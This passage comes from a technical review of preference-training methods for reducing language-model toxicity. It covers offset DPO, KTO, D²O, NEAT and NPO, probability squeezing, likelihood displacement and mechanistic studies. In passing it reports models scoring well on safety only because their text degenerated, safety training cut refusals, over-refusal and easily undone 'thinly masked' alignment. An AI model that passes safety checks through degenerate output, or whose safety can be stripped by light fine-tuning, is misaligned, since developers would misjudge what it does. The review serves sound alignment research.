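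If scores for the two answers are available, training can require a wider margin where they differ more. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset $\Delta$ from the margin:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ODPO}}=-\mathbb E\,[\log\sigma(m-\Delta)],\qquad \Delta=\log g.$$

The gap $g$ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The scores can come from a toxicity classifier or from human ratings. For a single pair, the loss simplifies to $\log(1+g\,e^{-m})$, which equals DPO's loss when $g=1$.

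Suppose a user wants a reply to a rude email. The preferred answer is civil and the rejected one is insulting. Partway through training, the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to give the civil answer and half as likely to give the insulting one. With $\beta=0.5$, the margin is $0.5\,(\log 2+\log 2)$, or 0.69.

| Method | Score gap | Loss | Weight on the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
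| DPO | any | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| DPO with an offset | 8 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| DPO with an offset | 1 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| DPO with an offset | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At this point, the policy has multiplied the odds of the civil answer over the insulting one by 4. With a gap of 8, the policy has to multiply those odds by 256 for the offset loss to fall to 0.41.

The policy can make the civil answer more likely relative to the insult without making the insult any less likely. Whole answers have tiny probabilities, so it could raise the civil one from one in a billion to 256 in a billion and leave the insult where it was. Both probabilities could also fall, as long as the insult's fell by a larger factor (a form of likelihood displacement). The offset gives the pair more weight in the gradient, but it divides that weight between the two answers exactly as DPO does.

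The offset also depends only on the size of the gap between the two scores, not where it lies. A pair scoring 4 and 2 gets the same offset as a pair scoring 0 and −2, although only the second may contain something harmful. Developers could pass the scores through a concave function first, so that gaps at the bottom count for more. Amini and colleagues tried one version of this, the difference between the logarithms of the two scores, when training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. It gave a better trade-off between reward and drift than the plain gap, but a worse one than the logarithm of the gap. To reach a reward of about 0.8, the policy drifted to a KL of about 1 with the plain gap and only about 0.4 with its logarithm.

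If toxicity scores are probabilities, the gap between two scores can't exceed 1, so the offset, which depends on the gap's logarithm, is never positive. The method then never requires a wider margin than DPO does and changes only the relative weights of pairs. At the start of training, a pair with a gap of 0.9 has a weight of 0.47 and one with a gap of 0.01 has a weight of 0.01, whereas DPO gives both 0.5. On that scale, the method works mostly by giving near-ties very little weight. Amini and colleagues don't specify the scale of their toxicity reward, but their reward for film reviews ran from 0 to 2.

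The toxicity test used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with toxicity scores above 0.3. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, generated two continuations for each prompt, and a hate-speech classifier scored them. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced average toxicity, while the offset version of DPO almost halved it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO reduced toxicity nearly as much as the offset version, which accounted for 57% of the best trade-offs between toxicity and KL.

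Strangely, DPO failed with 9,000 pairs but worked with 10,000. The offset may have sped up training without improving the result. The test measured average toxicity on 256 prompts, so it can't show whether the worst outputs improved. It also didn't measure fluency. On a separate summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred the offset version's summaries to DPO's in 48% to 62% of comparisons, depending on how randomly the models sampled.

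### Separate weights for good and bad examples

Users often rate a single answer with a thumbs up or down instead of comparing two. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on such ratings with a loss function based on *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses affect them more. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Combined with the curve they fitted, this means a gain of about 250 pounds is needed to balance a loss of 100.

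KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. Writing $\rho=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for an answer, its loss is

$$\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases}w_D\,[\,1-\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0))\,]&\text{if the answer is desirable},\\[2pt] w_U\,[\,1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho))\,]&\text{if it is undesirable}.\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Training treats it as a constant, so the gradient doesn't push the policy to increase it. Training can reduce the loss on an undesirable answer only by making that answer less likely, because the answer isn't paired with a preferred one whose probability could rise instead. In this respect, KTO penalises bad answers more directly than DPO.

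*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains KTO in terms of loss aversion, with a thumbs down producing a stronger gradient than a thumbs up, though it notes that both have a default weight of 1. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that KTO allows unequal weights but was evaluated with equal ones. This is true of the main comparisons, in which KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

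What Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend is the opposite of loss aversion. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, they generally got the best results when

$$1\le\frac{w_D\,n_D}{w_U\,n_U}\le\frac32,$$

which gives the desirable examples equal or slightly greater total weight. They suggest that good outputs matter more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks. For tasks like preventing toxicity, they say that giving the undesirable examples more total weight "may work better", but they don't test it.

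The totals matter because toxic examples are usually rare. With 9,000 acceptable answers and 1,000 toxic ones, the default weights give the acceptable answers nine times as much total weight. Developers would need $w_U=9$ to balance the two groups, and a higher value to favour avoiding toxicity.

One experiment suggests that this extra weight might hurt reasoning and mathematics performance. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on general chat data, keeping $w_U$ at 1 and varying $w_D$. Lowering $w_D$ from 1 to 0.5, so that undesirable examples counted double, reduced the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5 and the score on school mathematics problems from 53.5 to 47.0. Raising $w_D$ to 2 also lowered both scores, so the method is sensitive to changes in either direction.

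KTO's curve creates another problem for the tail. The push on an undesirable answer is strongest when $\rho$ equals $z_0$ and fades on both sides. With $\beta=0.1$, an answer whose $\rho$ is 50 above the reference point gets less than 3% of the maximum push. A 100-token answer reaches that level if the policy makes each token about 1.65 times as likely as the reference model does. A toxic answer that the policy strongly favours therefore gets almost no correction, and doubling $w_U$ hardly helps.

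Ethayarajh and colleagues see some benefit in KTO ignoring examples that strongly contradict the policy, because these are often mislabelled, but they acknowledge that it could also ignore hard examples that matter. When they replaced KTO's curve with a concave one, under which such answers still affect training, the mathematics score fell by 11 points and the reasoning score by 9.4. None of these benchmarks measures toxicity, so the concave version might still be better at reducing it.

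*Safe at the Margins* (2025) applied KTO to safety in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. KTO made the model safer, especially after supervised fine-tuning, but the rewards oscillated during training and the KL divergence spiked. A modified version, KTO-S, trained more steadily and made the model equally safe. DPO had a simpler objective than KTO in this setting because generating refusals always reduced the loss. That makes training easier but could also encourage over-refusal.

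### Using only human-labelled bad answers

Preferred answers can be toxic too, since a label means only that an answer was better than the one it was compared with. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, found a worrying amount of toxicity among the preferred answers in preference datasets. Because DPO would make those answers more likely, they keep only the answers that people rejected.

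Simply making the rejected answers less likely can destroy a model's other abilities. Duan and colleagues call this catastrophic unlearning. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), compares each bad answer with $K$ answers that the model itself generates. With the settings they used, and with $\hat r$ again standing for the implicit reward, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{D^2O}=-\mathbb E\,[\log\sigma(m)],\qquad m=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat r(x,y_i)-\hat r(x,y_l).$$

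This resembles DPO with an average in place of the preferred answer. If one of the $K$ generated answers is harmful, it accounts for only $1/K$ of the upward push on their probabilities.

Averaging also makes it harder to meet the margin by raising the probability of good answers. If the $y_i$ came from the reference model, the expected value of the first term would be $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. The policy could then create a positive margin, on average, only by making the bad answer less likely. Duan and colleagues instead sampled from the model at several stages of training, using prompts that included moral instructions, so the first term can rise to some extent. But they used 11 varied answers, and it is harder to make all of them more likely at once than to do so for one.

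They trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models scored the answers to 1,582 test prompts. The first score column below shows harm cost, so lower is better. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original Alpaca's. Ties don't count as wins.

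| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Unlearning bad answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| DPO, one human pair per prompt | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO, full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40% |
| DPO, human negatives and generated answers | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52% |
| D²O, same data as the row above | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |

D²O had the lowest harm score, lower even than DPO trained on 23 times as many human labels. It scored the same as the original model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Two annotators also rated answers to 200 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They found D²O the least harmful, and about as helpful as DPO trained on the full dataset.

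The last two rows are the most informative because they compare methods trained on the same data. Ordinary DPO reduced the harm score by 4.3 points with practically no drop in helpfulness. D²O's new loss function reduced the harm score by another 1.3 points but also lowered helpfulness by 1.3 points. So most of the reduction in harm came from replacing the human-preferred answers. Duan and colleagues acknowledge a significant drop in helpfulness compared with the original model.

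The moral instructions also mattered a lot. When Duan and colleagues generated the comparison answers without them, the harm score was 1.09, hardly better than Alpaca's. People labelled only the bad answers, but the method still needed a source of good ones. In another test on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, adding better positive examples selected with GPT-4o raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78 and barely changed harmfulness.

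### Asking the model for its worst answer

Qiao and colleagues create the missing bad examples during training. Their method, NEAT, tells the policy to act as a "helpless and harmful chatbot" and collects its answer. The full version also collects an answer given under instructions to be helpful and harmless. A reward model then scores these together with the answers already in the dataset. The loss has three parts:

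$$\mathcal L_{\text{NEAT}}=\mathcal L_{\text{best}}+a\,\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}+b\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{worst}}\mid x).$$

The first part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answer. The second part is positive whenever the policy gives a lower-scoring answer a higher probability per token than a higher-scoring one, and zero once the order is right. The second part requires no margin, so it doesn't depend on how much worse the lower-scoring answer is.

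The third part applies only to the lowest-scoring answer, and raising a good answer's probability can't reduce it. It is also unbounded, and as with RePULSe's suppression loss, its push on the bad answer doesn't weaken as that answer becomes rarer. DPO, by contrast, gives a pair less weight as the model learns to separate its two answers. NEAT also has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves, so the supervised part has to keep the text coherent.

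The size of the third part doesn't depend on the score either. If a safety-trained model refuses the harmful instruction, the lowest-scoring answer may be acceptable, but it still gets the full penalty.

Qiao and colleagues tested NEAT on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Perplexity, a rough measure of fluency, is lower for text to which a model assigns a higher probability.

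| Method | Average reward | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −4.96 | 13.2 |
| DPO | −4.05 | 18.6 |
| Ranking loss without the penalty (RRHF) | −3.91 | 16.9 |
| NEAT, harmful instruction only | −3.43 | 14.5 |
| NEAT, both instructions | −2.56 | 14.7 |

The fluency figures are reassuring, given how aggressive the penalty is. But adding the helpful instruction improved the reward by 0.87 points, more than the 0.48-point gap between NEAT with the harmful instruction alone and the ranking method. Learning from better answers may therefore matter more here than the penalty. Testing NEAT without the penalty would settle the question, but Qiao and colleagues don't report that experiment.

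The experiments don't measure toxicity, and their reward model also scored the answers used in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also compared answers to 30 test prompts, preferring NEAT (with the harmful instruction only) 20 times, DPO six times, and neither four times. The published examples concern screwdrivers, chipped nails and shoehorns, so they provide little evidence about harmful requests.

### Later work, and the case for a lighter penalty

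SafeDPO, a 2026 method, replaces the graded offset with a yes-or-no safety label for each answer. As *Suan* (2026) and *BSO* (2026) describe it, SafeDPO reverses a pair if the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. It then requires an extra margin wherever one answer is safe and the other is not. A large gap in style or accuracy no longer adds an offset. But a yes-or-no label can't separate a mild insult from a threat, and the policy can still meet the margin by making the safe answer more likely. *BSO* calls the margin a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the constrained problem that SafeDPO sets out to solve.

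Developers can also account for severity when choosing pairs. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) samples several answers from the policy, picks a pair using a reward model and a cost model, and then trains with DPO. If none of the answers is explicitly unsafe, it rejects an unhelpful one with a poor balance of safety and helpfulness.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that DPO already puts too much emphasis on rejected answers. They find that rejected answers dominate the loss, so training often fails to make the preferred answers more likely. This can happen because a preferred answer's probability can't rise above 1, while the margin can keep growing as the rejected answer's log-probability falls without limit. Cho and colleagues bound the influence of rejected answers and report better results than with existing methods.

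*GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the penalty token by token. An insulting answer may contain mostly ordinary words, and DPO lowers the probability of all of them along with the insult. *GAW-PO* gives smaller weights to tokens whose penalty seems likely to interfere with good behaviour, and it never penalises a token more than DPO would. It could be combined with an offset for severity, so that a toxic pair gets a larger total weight that falls mainly on the offending words.

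Rejected answers may also be easier or harder to learn from than preferred ones. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a brief, strict safe answer paired with a detailed harmful one. A policy can then overfit to one type of answer and learn too little from the other. A larger fixed weight on rejected answers could make this imbalance worse.

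Tests of text quality support some of this caution. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) trains a small add-on that makes a model imitate a safer version of itself. DPO alone made the model safer but degraded its text, while supervised fine-tuning alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little. Using both produced fluent and safe output, which fits NEAT's reliance on a supervised term. *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (2025) reports that DPO improved both toxicity measures in a system that completes search queries, but the version without detoxification had the best generation scores.

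A model can even score well on safety because its text is so poor. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) studied a different technique, which edits a model's weights to remove harmful behaviour. Unsafe responses largely disappeared, but most of the models had begun to repeat themselves so badly that the safety judge found nothing to flag. An unbounded penalty on bad answers could produce the same misleading result, so a low toxicity score means little unless the text is still readable.

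## What happens in the model when a response is penalised

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so when a penalty lowers the probability of a toxic response, the probability of other responses has to rise. A pure penalty doesn't specify which ones. Most of the freed probability tends to go to whatever the model was already most likely to write, which could be a good answer, a string of repeated words, or something worse than the penalised response.

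### Where the probability goes

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a neutral one with probability 0.70, a refusal with probability 0.20 and a toxic one with probability 0.10. Each has its own logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit. One gradient step of size $\eta$ against the toxic response changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,\pi_i\ \text{ for the other responses},\qquad \Delta z_{\text{toxic}}=-\eta\,(1-\pi_{\text{toxic}}).$$

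With $\eta=2$, the neutral response's logit rises by 1.4, the refusal's rises by 0.4 and the toxic response's falls by 1.8. After rescaling, their probabilities are about 0.90, 0.095 and 0.005. The toxic response is now very unlikely, but the refusal has also lost about half its probability, even though it was not penalised.

This happens because each of the other logits rises in proportion to its response's probability. The odds of the neutral response over the refusal therefore grow by a factor of $e^{2(0.70-0.20)}$, from 3.5 to 9.5. Deleting the toxic response and scaling up the other two would have kept the odds at 3.5, with probabilities of 0.78 for the neutral response and 0.22 for the refusal. The optimum of the standard objective, with its KL penalty, also keeps these odds if the two responses earn the same reward. The refusal therefore loses probability to the neutral response because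 of the path that the gradient updates take, and in this idealised case a KL penalty would eventually correct the shift.

The side effect depends on how common the toxic response was to begin with. In the next table, the neutral response always starts out 3.5 times as likely as the refusal, and the step size is still 2.

| Toxic before | Toxic after | Refusal before | Refusal after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
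| 50% | 16% | 11% | 12% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 20% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.003% | 22% | 8.6% |

In the last row, the step lowers toxicity by a tenth of a percentage point and refusals by almost 14 points. This is a concern for any method that keeps strongly penalising answers that have already become rare, as RePULSe's suppression loss and NEAT's penalty do.

The outcome can be much worse than a few lost refusals. Suppose the model gives a polite, detailed plan for harassing someone with probability 0.70 and a crude insult with probability 0.10. A toxicity classifier may flag only the insult, in which case the same step raises the probability of the plan to 0.90. The model has then become more harmful, even though its measured toxicity has fallen by a factor of about 20.

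### The squeezing effect in trained models

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows that when one option in a single prediction is penalised, it always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They also report that it tends to be stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few options, as pretrained language models normally do, and when the penalised option is already unlikely. Answers in a fixed preference dataset are often unlikely under the model being trained, because people or other models wrote them.

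To test this in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples at a time from two preference datasets. During DPO, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred answers, the rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text. None of these log-probabilities rose, but those of the rejected answers fell fastest, so the margin between preferred and rejected answers kept growing, as the loss requires.

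Ren and Sutherland then looked for where the missing probability had gone. At each token of the preferred answers, they recorded the log-probability of the token the model ranked most likely. The sum of these over an answer rose on average from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The preferred answers had gained less during supervised fine-tuning, rising from −130 to −90. The models now gave much more probability to the tokens they already ranked first, whether those were good or bad. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why such models start repeating phrases.

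Their remedy is odd but logical. If penalising unlikely answers causes the trouble, developers can first make those answers likelier, by running supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. The resulting model was slightly worse than the ordinary one before DPO. After four passes of DPO it won 69% of comparisons according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. I wouldn't carry this over to toxicity without

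 a good deal of testing, though, because it means teaching the model to write toxic answers first. Ren and Sutherland justify the method by noting that both answers in a pair are often reasonably good, which isn't true when one of them is abusive.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks well below the preferred ones. DPO reduces the weight on such pairs, but often not by enough. The paper attributes the problem to the unregulated penalty rather than to preference training itself. If an assistant is already mostly civil, nearly all toxic rejected answers are easy negatives, so adding weight for severity strengthens the penalty on the pairs where squeezing is worst.

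All of this describes single updates. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) warns against extrapolating from one update to a whole training run, because the model keeps changing and the positive examples affect it at the same time. The three-response example shows the direction of the first update, but the final model may not reflect it.

### When the preferred answer loses probability too

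DPO pairs each penalty with a reward, which should help. If the refusal is the preferred answer and the toxic response is the rejected one, a step of size 2 raises the refusal's logit by 2, lowers the toxic response's logit by 2 and leaves the neutral response's logit unchanged. The refusal's probability then rises from 0.20 to 0.67.

In practice, preferred answers often lose probability even though training pushes them up, for two reasons that the example leaves out. First, answers are many tokens long, and once the preferred and rejected answers diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different contexts, so the upward push on one and the downward push on the other no longer cancel. Second, responses share the same internal representations, so changing the probability of one also changes the probability of others.

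Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the training loss falls. They call it benign if the probability shifts to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, the model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement in a single prompt. After some supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on that prompt alone, and repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair of answers. The probabilities below are averages at the point of the largest fall.

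| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

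The result in the first row is harmless. In the other rows, training a model to prefer one word over a near-synonym made it more likely to output a word with the opposite meaning.

Some simple geometry explains how. A model chooses its next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and DPO moves that state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Give each word two invented coordinates, one for disagreement and one for emphasis: "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (−0.2, −1). Moving that way lowers the score of "Never" by 1.24 per unit, but it also lowers "No" by 0.2 and raises "Yes" by 0.2. Most of the disagreement that the two words share has cancelled out, and what remains happens to point towards agreement. (Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves,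 which pushes "No" back up, so the preferred word doesn't always lose.)

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the preferred answers lost. Counting how many edits separate the two texts did not predict this.

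In the most important result for safety, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests, but the models ended up refusing fewer. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and preferred a refusal to an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the preferred one. The models were already fairly safe, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on test prompts. The training did not aim to make the models more helpful, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain the drop.

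Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised the refusal rate less.

Ren and Sutherland expect answers sampled from the policy to cause less squeezing, because the policy gives them higher probability. But Razin's answers did come from the models being trained, so sampling from the policy evidently isn't enough to prevent damage when the two answers are nearly interchangeable. In detoxification, an equivalent pair would be two civil answers with toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.05. Such a pair carries almost no information about toxicity but might still do damage. This is a reason to give near-ties very little weight, as DPO with an offset does.

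Razin and colleagues measured refusals, not how toxic the answers were. They also note that DPO usually improves general instruction following, so displacement must often be benign.

### A penalty that fades

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, looked for a penalty that would make a model forget part of its training data, known as *unlearning*, without ruining the model. The obvious method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the text to be forgotten. Like NEAT's penalty, its loss has no lower bound, so the push away from that text never weakens. They found that models trained this way soon lost their general abilities and wrote gibberish.

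Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) takes the DPO loss and drops the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac2\beta\,\mathbb E\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This can't fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta},$$

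which is 1 at the start and shrinks as the policy gives the answer less often than the reference model does. With $\beta=0.1$, once each token of a 100-token answer has become 1.65 times less likely, the weight is down to about 0.013. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stops shrinking and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

In the three-response example, the first step is the same for gradient ascent and NPO. A second full step of gradient ascent would cut the toxic response from 0.5% to 0.01% and the refusal from 9.5% to 2.1%. With NPO and $\beta=1$, the second step is only a tenth as strong, so the toxic response falls to 0.4% and the refusal to 8.2%. NPO limits how long the squeezing lasts, but it doesn't weaken the first step, even for a response that was already rare. This is because the weight depends on the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under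 the reference model, and both can be low without changing that ratio.

Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple classifier, that the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. They then tested both methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, trying to make it behave as if it had never seen some of the biographies of 200 fictitious authors. When it had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the other authors succeeded while largely preserving the model's abilities. The ordinary training also improved the forgetting, up to a point, perhaps because it preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts.

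These experiments used facts about imaginary people, so they don't establish that NPO reduces toxicity. Insults can take any number of forms, so there is no definite text to forget as there is with a fact. A bounded loss should still be a safer starting point than an unbounded one, because the collapse it avoids depends little on what the penalised text says.

### Is it better to learn what to reject?

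Despite these hazards, *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, argues on principle for relying on penalties. In Cheng's view, no finite set of comparisons can capture what makes one answer better than another, because that depends on the user and the situation and mixes accuracy, tone and detail, among other things. Prohibitions, Cheng argues, are separate and checkable. They also accumulate, since a new one never makes an old violation acceptable, and after enough of them almost any remaining answer is good enough. Cheng adds that people asked which answer is better sometimes choose the one that agrees with them, which teaches models to flatter, and that a list of errors contains no such bias.

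Much of the evidence cited for penalising bad responses alone is weaker than it looks. Distributional Dispreference Optimization and KTO also rely on good examples, and NPO worked best when combined with ordinary training.

The best evidence comes from mathematics. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) penalises wrong solutions without rewarding right ones, and by Cheng's account this matches PPO and GRPO on mathematics benchmarks. That sounds remarkable, but a short calculation makes it less so. Probabilities always add up to one, so

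$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0,$$

and therefore

$$\sum_{\text{right}}\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=-\sum_{\text{wrong}}\pi\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

If the samples come from the current policy, rewarding every right answer produces the same average update as penalising every wrong one. Real training uses small batches and several updates per batch, so the results can differ, but they should be roughly equal.

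The equality fails for a fixed dataset, because a rejected answer turns up as often as the dataset contains it, even after the policy has almost stopped giving it. If the penalty doesn't fade, it keeps pushing that answer's probability down. Fixed data therefore gives developers a reason to rely more on good examples. When the policy generates its own samples, the penalty on an answer shrinks as the answer becomes rare. This protects the rest of the distribution, but it also means that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves rare toxic answers in place. Methods that seek out rare failures lose some of this protection.

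Toxicity also differs from mathematics in which responses remain likely after a penalty. A model that can nearly solve a problem may spread its wrong answers widely while its right ones agree, so the most likely alternative to a wrong answer is often correct. After a hostile prompt, however, the most likely alternative to one insult may be another insult. Toxicity is also less clear-cut than Cheng's prohibitions, since the people who rated the Jigsaw comments often disagreed. Moreover, a model that refuses everything breaks no prohibition. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may need positive examples, and proposes penalties for safety and preferences for the rest, which is similar to scoring harm and helpfulness separately.

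The choice of bad examples may matter as much as their weight. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and cites a finding that models learn more from near misses than from random errors. This seems to conflict with Razin's advice to use pairs of clearly distinct responses. The two are compatible if the rejected answer is something the policy could plausibly write and the preferred answer differs from it in substance. For a rude email, that would mean pairing a realistic insult with a civil reply, rather than using random abuse or two versions of the same polite refusal. This approach would be worth testing directly.

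### Does training remove the ability or bypass it?

A model that no longer writes toxic text may still be able to produce it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. Each layer adds vectors to the model's running internal state, and some of those vectors make particular words more likely. Lee and colleagues first used the Jigsaw comments to find a direction in the internal state that separates toxic from non-toxic text. They then searched the model for vectors pointing the same way and found several that promoted swearwords and insults. Subtracting one of these from the final layer reduced average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors influence what the model writes.

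Lee and colleagues then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Toxicity on 1,199 especially provocative prompts fell to 0.208, with a small loss of fluency. But the weights had barely changed, and the toxic vectors were still there. Small changes across many layers had shifted the internal state so that it triggered those vectors less often. When they made seven of the vectors easier to trigger, toxicity returned to 0.458 and fluency stayed the same.

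Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the change is slight and spread out but dispute the role of the toxic vectors. They set selected neurons in the original models (each neuron controls one vector) to their average activity after DPO, and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced.

| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed |
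| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons account for 24% of the effect in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in the other models. The four groups in the last column account for far more. They are the neurons that point towards toxicity and became less active, and those that point away from it and became more active, each split by whether their activity was positive or negative before training. Together these groups include every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is more than half of the neurons in the layers studied, so it isn't surprising that copying all of them reproduces the effect. The result is better evidence against the earlier explanation than for a simple new one.

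The two studies can be reconciled. Lee and colleagues showed that a few vectors are enough to bring toxicity back, but this doesn't mean that DPO worked mainly by reducing the activation of those vectors, and Yang's measurements suggest that it didn't.

Both groups suspect that the change is spread so thinly because training pushes the model to stay close to the reference model. If so, the KL penalty that keeps the text fluent may also preserve the toxic ability. Yang and colleagues infer that harmful abilities are only "thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back, but they didn't test this by randomly disturbing trained models. Neither group tried a heavier penalty on the worst answers or a weaker KL penalty, so it is unknown whether the objectives in the earlier sections would remove more of the ability.

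Older work on safety training in general supports the pessimistic reading. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which further fine-tuning, sometimes on as few as 100 examples, undid a model's alignment. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which removing a carefully chosen 3% of the parameters also undid it, and another in which safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a response. A low toxicity score therefore applies only to the model as tested, and developers who fine-tune it again, even for an unrelated purpose, need to repeat the test.

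## How toxicity and lost helpfulness are measured

Common ways of summarising thousands of toxicity scores can rank the same models in different orders, so the choice of summary partly determines which training method seems to produce less toxic text. Few tests are large enough to detect outputs rarer than one in 1,000. Testers also need to measure how much helpfulness the model lost in training, because a model can avoid toxicity by refusing to answer or by writing nonsense.

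### Different rankings from the same scores

Suppose a classifier gives clean text a toxicity score of 0.05 and abusive text a score of 0.90. Model E gives abusive responses 2% of the time on every prompt. Model F always gives abusive responses to 2% of prompts and never to the rest. Model G is never abusive, but its responses are always a little rude and score 0.30.

| Measure | Model E | Model F | Model G |
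| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.30 |
| Responses scoring at least 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Prompts with at least one such response in 25 | 40% | 2% | 0% |
| Expected maximum toxicity, 25 samples | 0.39 | 0.067 | 0.30 |
| Average of the worst 5% of all responses | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Average score on the worst 2% of prompts | 0.067 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

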